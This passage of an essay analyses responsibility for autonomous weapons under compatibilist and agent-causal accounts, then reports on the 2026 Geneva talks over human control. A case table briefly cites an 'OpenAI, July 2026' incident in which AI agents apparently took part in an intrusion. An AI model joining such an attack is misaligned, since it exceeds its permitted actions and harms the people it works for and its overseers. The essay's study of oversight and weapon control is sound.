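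Still, handing over decisions creates a difficulty for libertarians, who have to find a free act and connect the harm to it. This gets harder as the steps between the act and the harm multiply, and the programmers of a learning weapon may have made no single choice that a later attack depended on. But compatibilists also face Vargas's objection about foresight, as the Patriot case showed, so the difficulty gives no special reason to prefer compatibilism.

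A better reason to use the compatibilist theory is that engineers and regulators can apply it. They can measure how a system's behaviour changes when the reasons change, and find out who understood the system. Nobody can design or test for agent causation, and an agent either has this power or lacks it, whereas control over machines comes in degrees. Someone who firmly believes in agent causation could still use the tracking and tracing conditions to decide which weapons an army may buy.

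### Agent causation with responsiveness to reasons

One might want an account of control to include both agent causation and responsiveness to reasons, since agent causation could explain why an act is a person's own, while responsiveness explains why she was fit to perform it. An addict and a healthy person might each cause their acts, but only the healthy person can take account of the reasons against them.

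Martinez supports agent causation but concludes that it does not fit straightforwardly with the standard theory of reasons-responsiveness. One source of the trouble is the conditionals that define responsiveness. Let R stand for a strong reason to spare a man, and S for the soldier's sparing him. A fully responsive soldier satisfies R □→ S, which means that she spares him in all the most similar situations where the reason is present. But if nothing settles her choice until she acts, then among situations exactly alike up to that point, she spares him in some and shoots in others. R □→ S is therefore false of her, however humane she is.

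Fischer and Ravizza's one-scenario requirement has the opposite problem. It would exclude hardly anyone whom agent-causal theorists count as free, because anyone who is free to act on a reason she sees has such a scenario available.

Probabilities offer a way to measure responsiveness when an agent's choices are not certain. Suppose one soldier would spare the man in 95 out of 100 such situations and another in 40. The first is more responsive, though neither is certain to spare him. Clarke and O'Connor could both accept this, because they think that reasons make choices more or less likely. However, the measure then depends only on the probabilities, and agent causation adds nothing to it. One also has to say which probability is high enough, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do when they ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability.

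Martinez thinks, more radically, that the failure points to a general problem with reasons-responsive theories, and that the most plausible one will not define responsiveness by what would happen in other possible situations. Sartorio similarly proposes looking only at the actual causes of an act, including the absence of certain reasons.

If he is right, this affects the people in a weapon system more than the machine. Engineers can still ask what the software would do if a child were present, because its response is settled in advance. The difficulty arises when they treat the operator as another component and ask what she would do. Tests with planted civilians or false alarms usefully show how often she resists a bad recommendation, but not whether a particular approval was up to her.

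### Four cases under both accounts

The verdicts in the last column are inferences. They assume that the machines have no agent-causal power and that the people do.

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Agent causation |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | The system did not respond to the reason to spare friendly aircraft, and the public reports identify nobody who understood its faults and could correct them | People authored both attacks, believing that the targets were missiles |
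| Gaza, on the officers' account | The process did not respond to the reasons to spare a man marked by mistake, but some commanders may have met the tracing condition | An officer authored each approval, and commanders authored the rules that left him 20 seconds |
| Professor's correspondence | The agent failed to respond to her duty to students, and tracing depends on what she understood about it | Nobody authored the individual refusals, though she authored the delegation |
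| OpenAI, July 2026 | The attack tracked nobody's reasons, and no one is known to have understood the danger and been able to stop it | No person authored the intrusion, though staff authored the tests and the restart |

The accounts differ most over Gaza. If B. described his work accurately, he could have withheld each approval, so he had whatever power agent-causal theorists believe in and used it dozens of times a day. The approvals were his acts, but they gave almost no protection to a man the program had marked by mistake. A rule that required only a free human decision before each strike would permit this arrangement. Agent-causal theorists can say that the officer's ignorance and haste affect how much blame he deserves, and O'Connor can add that a person needs to be aware of her reasons to use the power well. Both points are reasonable, but they bring back the tracking condition's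 concern with information and responsiveness.

An agent-causal account would give the same verdict in the professor's case if her agent had treated the students well. She would have authored the delegation, and nobody would have authored the individual replies. An account of control has to distinguish a well-run agent from a badly run one, and agent causation by itself does not. It does help settle whether an excuse from the agent could ever replace one from the professor. If the agent does not act in its own right, the student can complain only to people.

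The OpenAI verdict depends most heavily on the assumption about machines. If the agents had a two-way power, each one that joined the attack would have authored its part, and each one that refused would have settled the matter the other way, much like Alice in different replays. The known facts do not require such a power, because the agents had received different messages and had different tasks, and software can respond differently to these without any power of its own to do otherwise.

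## The Geneva talks of 2026: what states agreed about human control

Nobody can test a weapon for agent causation, so governments that want to regulate autonomous weapons have to write rules about what people know, decide and can stop. Early on 5 September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text that requires "control and human judgment" over such weapons. In November their governments gave them two more years to turn the text into an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be a treaty.

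### The Convention and its expert group

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The weapons covered by its protocols include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but countries frustrated by the talks on landmines wrote their own treaty elsewhere, according to NPR's report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, published by WGCU. The United States never ratified that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the convention might be stricter, but some of the main military powers would probably stay out.

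The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their five-yearly Review Conference in 2021, a majority wanted to start negotiating new law, and Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it. In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts the more modest task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its" nature (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states that disagreed about new law could still work on the same draft. The group met for 30 days over three years, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft between sessions.

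### Which weapons the text covers

By December 2025 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *Rolling Text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set its target parameters. This addresses the worry that Article 36 raised in 2013, when the British government seemed ready to treat setting parameters as human control.

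The experts kept this approach. On the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, in den Bosch put on record that the group understood the final paragraph to refer to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore can't take an attack drone out of the category by selling it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

The paragraph seems to make an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only name a class of targets and leave the weapon to identify which objects belong to that class, the weapon stays in the category. The exception resembles the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator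 has selected.

In the earlier example, a commander approves an attack on an armoured column at one o'clock, and the column surrenders half an hour later. She chose the column herself, so the exception might cover her aircraft, even though nobody can recall it and it cannot recognise a white flag. However, the aircraft is capable of choosing targets, and in den Bosch said that capability governs the whole paragraph. The exception is reasonable for a missile that reaches its target within seconds of the decision, but much less so for an aircraft that arrives an hour later. His explanation did not mention time.

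### What the text requires

A week later in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists these elements besides the description of the weapons:

- The laws of war apply to these weapons, and certain prohibitions and regulations follow.
- States must ensure control and human judgement so that they comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. The text specifies how people exercise them.
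- States should reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life. Underlying this is a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.
- Further measures concern responsibility and accountability.

The phrase he used does not include the word "meaningful". During the talks, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states had pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The chair, the United States and Türkiye all described the final requirement as one of "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". In a statement delivered on 1 September, published in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged states to apply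 "human" to both words. Someone could argue from the final wording that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgement. But France and Italy both described the text as being about human control, so the difference in wording may not matter.

The draft that the experts were revising that week had been more specific. Docherty listed four measures in its paragraph on control:

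- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
- Commanders limit its use, for example by type of target, area, duration, scale and number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the targets or the parameters of the mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

It is unclear how much of this stayed in the report. Panama regretted that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying judgement and control. On the last evening, Türkiye was still interpreting a clause on mission parameters, which it considered compatible with autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised. But a week later, France listed restrictions on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

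### What the final night removed

Human Rights Watch found these changes in the adopted text, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on them:

- It no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons.
- It no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.
- It no longer mentions ethical considerations.
- It covers only the laws of war, where the draft had covered international law in general.

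IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises the Washington Post's account of how this happened. The US and Russian delegations, with about ten legal experts each, spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the UN's cameras had gone off and civil society observers had left. They also deleted a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but Austria said publicly that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute.

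The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon whose effects nobody can predict will often be indiscriminate, so there is a case that some of the cuts are harmless. But the Red Cross had valued the deleted requirements because they put that ban into practice. Without them, the commander must still avoid indiscriminate attacks, though the text gives her fewer things to check.

### The November conference

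The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended early on Saturday. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the parties settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to A News, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

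Russia had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. The United States also holds that existing law suffices, and went into the conference proposing a five-year timetable to draft non-binding guidelines. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused the Russians of deliberately dragging out the discussion, but said the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

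Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Some of these supporters were half-hearted. NPR listed France and Germany among the countries calling for binding rules, while the Guardian listed them among the opponents. In September, France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards any mandate that everyone could accept, which is consistent with both reports.

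### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the experts' draft good enough to start negotiations, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

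The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. The status of these targets rarely changes between a person's decision and the attack. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. The rule doesn't remove the problem completely, because a tank's crew can surrender before the attack. A News reported that after the conference the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

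### The American directive

The United States has its own rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, the requirement applies to commanders and operators, and to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

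The directive's wording is no more precise than that of the Geneva text. "Appropriate levels" allows for the right amount of judgement to vary from weapon to weapon, but gives no way of determining it. The directive is stricter in one respect, because it requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement. The Geneva text no longer mentions design, but it does mention control, a word that does not appear in the directive's central requirement.

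谭 (2026) notes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, another summary of the Post's reporting, that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble text that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. This need not be hypocrisy, since a government may think a rule sensible for its own forces and still refuse to let other states hold it to that rule, especially if it wants to be free to change it. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had published no new version. A state that relies on its own policy to guarantee human control can change that policy without other states' agreement.

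### Does the text require tracking?

The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to the relevant reasons and facts. The clauses closest to it are the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The July draft, for example, prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that attacks every large vehicle fails this test on a road that ambulances also use, because it does not distinguish ambulances from other large vehicles.

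These clauses also settle whose reasons count, which the Patriot case left open. The relevant reasons are those the law recognises, so a crude weapon does not satisfy the clauses merely because it serves a cynical commander's plan. In Veluwenkamp's terms, these reasons are normative.

But cuts on the last night removed any mention of ethics from the final text, which narrowed the range of reasons a weapon must be able to respond to. The laws of war permit an attack on exhausted conscripts who are retreating, though a human pilot might let them go. A weapon that cannot respond to such reasons is not defective under the text. Soldiers are free to show mercy that the law does not require, and an army that replaces them with machines loses that restraint everywhere at once. This is a reason to hold machines to a higher legal standard than soldiers, even if the same standard seems fair for any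 single attack.

Removing "reliable" also matters because a weapon that classifies objects by probability needs a reliability threshold. The deleted wording set no threshold, but it would have obliged governments to defend the one they chose.

The text also treats control as a means of complying with the law. A state could therefore argue that a weapon that complies was under enough control, however little any person did. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war, and a commentary from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than restate those laws. If they are right, the requirement adds nothing to the duty not to attack unlawfully. Article 36 wanted control partly because it thought the law gets its authority from people who could break it and choose not to, and that reason would apply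 even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

### Can rules on use alone secure tracing?

A commander can satisfy the tracing condition if she understands the weapon and knows that she may have to answer for it, so rules about use alone can in principle be enough. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects covers much of the technical understanding she needs, and the measures on accountability bear on the moral understanding. But "can be understood" is as loose as "in the position to understand", so an army might claim to comply because the test results exist in a file that its commanders have never seen.

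Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) called users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Most of that understanding can come only from the people who build and test the weapon. A rule on use can put some pressure on developers to provide it. If commanders may not launch weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate, their army has a reason to refuse any weapon that comes without honest test results. This works only when commanders realise that they lack information, and the Patriot crews, who thought they understood their system, did not.

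The text still covers one step that comes before a weapon is used. Paragraph 37 concerns legal reviews, in which a state examines whether a weapon is lawful. But the United States said that the experts had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modified systems. After a software update, a commander may be relying on a review of an earlier version of the weapon. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The commander can manage without the source code, but someone ought to tell her if the training data contained hardly any pictures of surrendering soldiers.

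Traceability and explainability matter most after an attack. Without records that show why a weapon struck, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was the software, the settings or the order, and the next commander will learn nothing from the attack. People could then keep excusing a fault as unforeseeable long after they should have known about it.

### A decision close to each attack

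None of the clauses that delegates described includes Asaro's requirement that a person decide shortly before each attack. Italy said people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The earlier draft's limits on area, duration and type of target belong to what Wood calls the policy loop, in which people set the rules that the weapon follows.

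The experts' description of the weapons explains this, because it excludes any weapon that needs a person's approval for every target. A rule requiring such approval would amount to a ban on all of them, but a majority of the states present wanted to ban only some and regulate the rest.

The same description excludes the practices alleged in Gaza, because software that proposes names for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if he barely looks at them. The deleted provision on reviewing targets identified by AI was the part of the text most likely to apply to such approvals. AI was already in use for identifying targets. The Post had reported that the US military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many analysts working in parallel could have checked each target carefully at that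 rate, but the figure does not show whether they did.

### Should a treaty define control?

The best argument for leaving "control" undefined is that any simple definition would be wrong for some weapons. A ship's missile defence system has to react in seconds, and a drone that searches a valley for hours does not. If a treaty defined control as approval by a person, an army could comply by having officers approve target lists they never examine. Technology will also change faster than 128 states can amend a treaty by consensus. Lawyers are used to open terms. Nobody has a formula for excessive civilian harm, but armies have learned to apply that standard through manuals, training and occasional trials. Without an open term, states might not have reached an agreement. Russia could accept a text that mentions control because it expects to decide for itself what control involves.

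The main argument on the other side is that if each state decides what control requires, the requirement excludes nothing that a state wants to do. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that might undermine the law. The comparison with civilian harm is weaker than it looks, because soldiers and courts have judged many attacks by that standard, whereas hardly anyone has had to judge in public whether a commander controlled an autonomous weapon. An instruction to ensure control also gives engineers little guidance on what to build.

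A treaty can avoid both problems by leaving the word's meaning open and listing minimum measures that every state must take. The July draft did roughly this. Its limits on time and area, and its requirement that people can deactivate the weapon, suit very different systems, and an inspector could check them. A sensible addition would require that someone who can stop the weapon has seen how it performed in tests and sees new results after every update. That would write into law a strict version of tracing, under which it is not enough that somebody could have understood the weapon. The experts can return to this in 2027, but they will still need Russia and the United States to agree.
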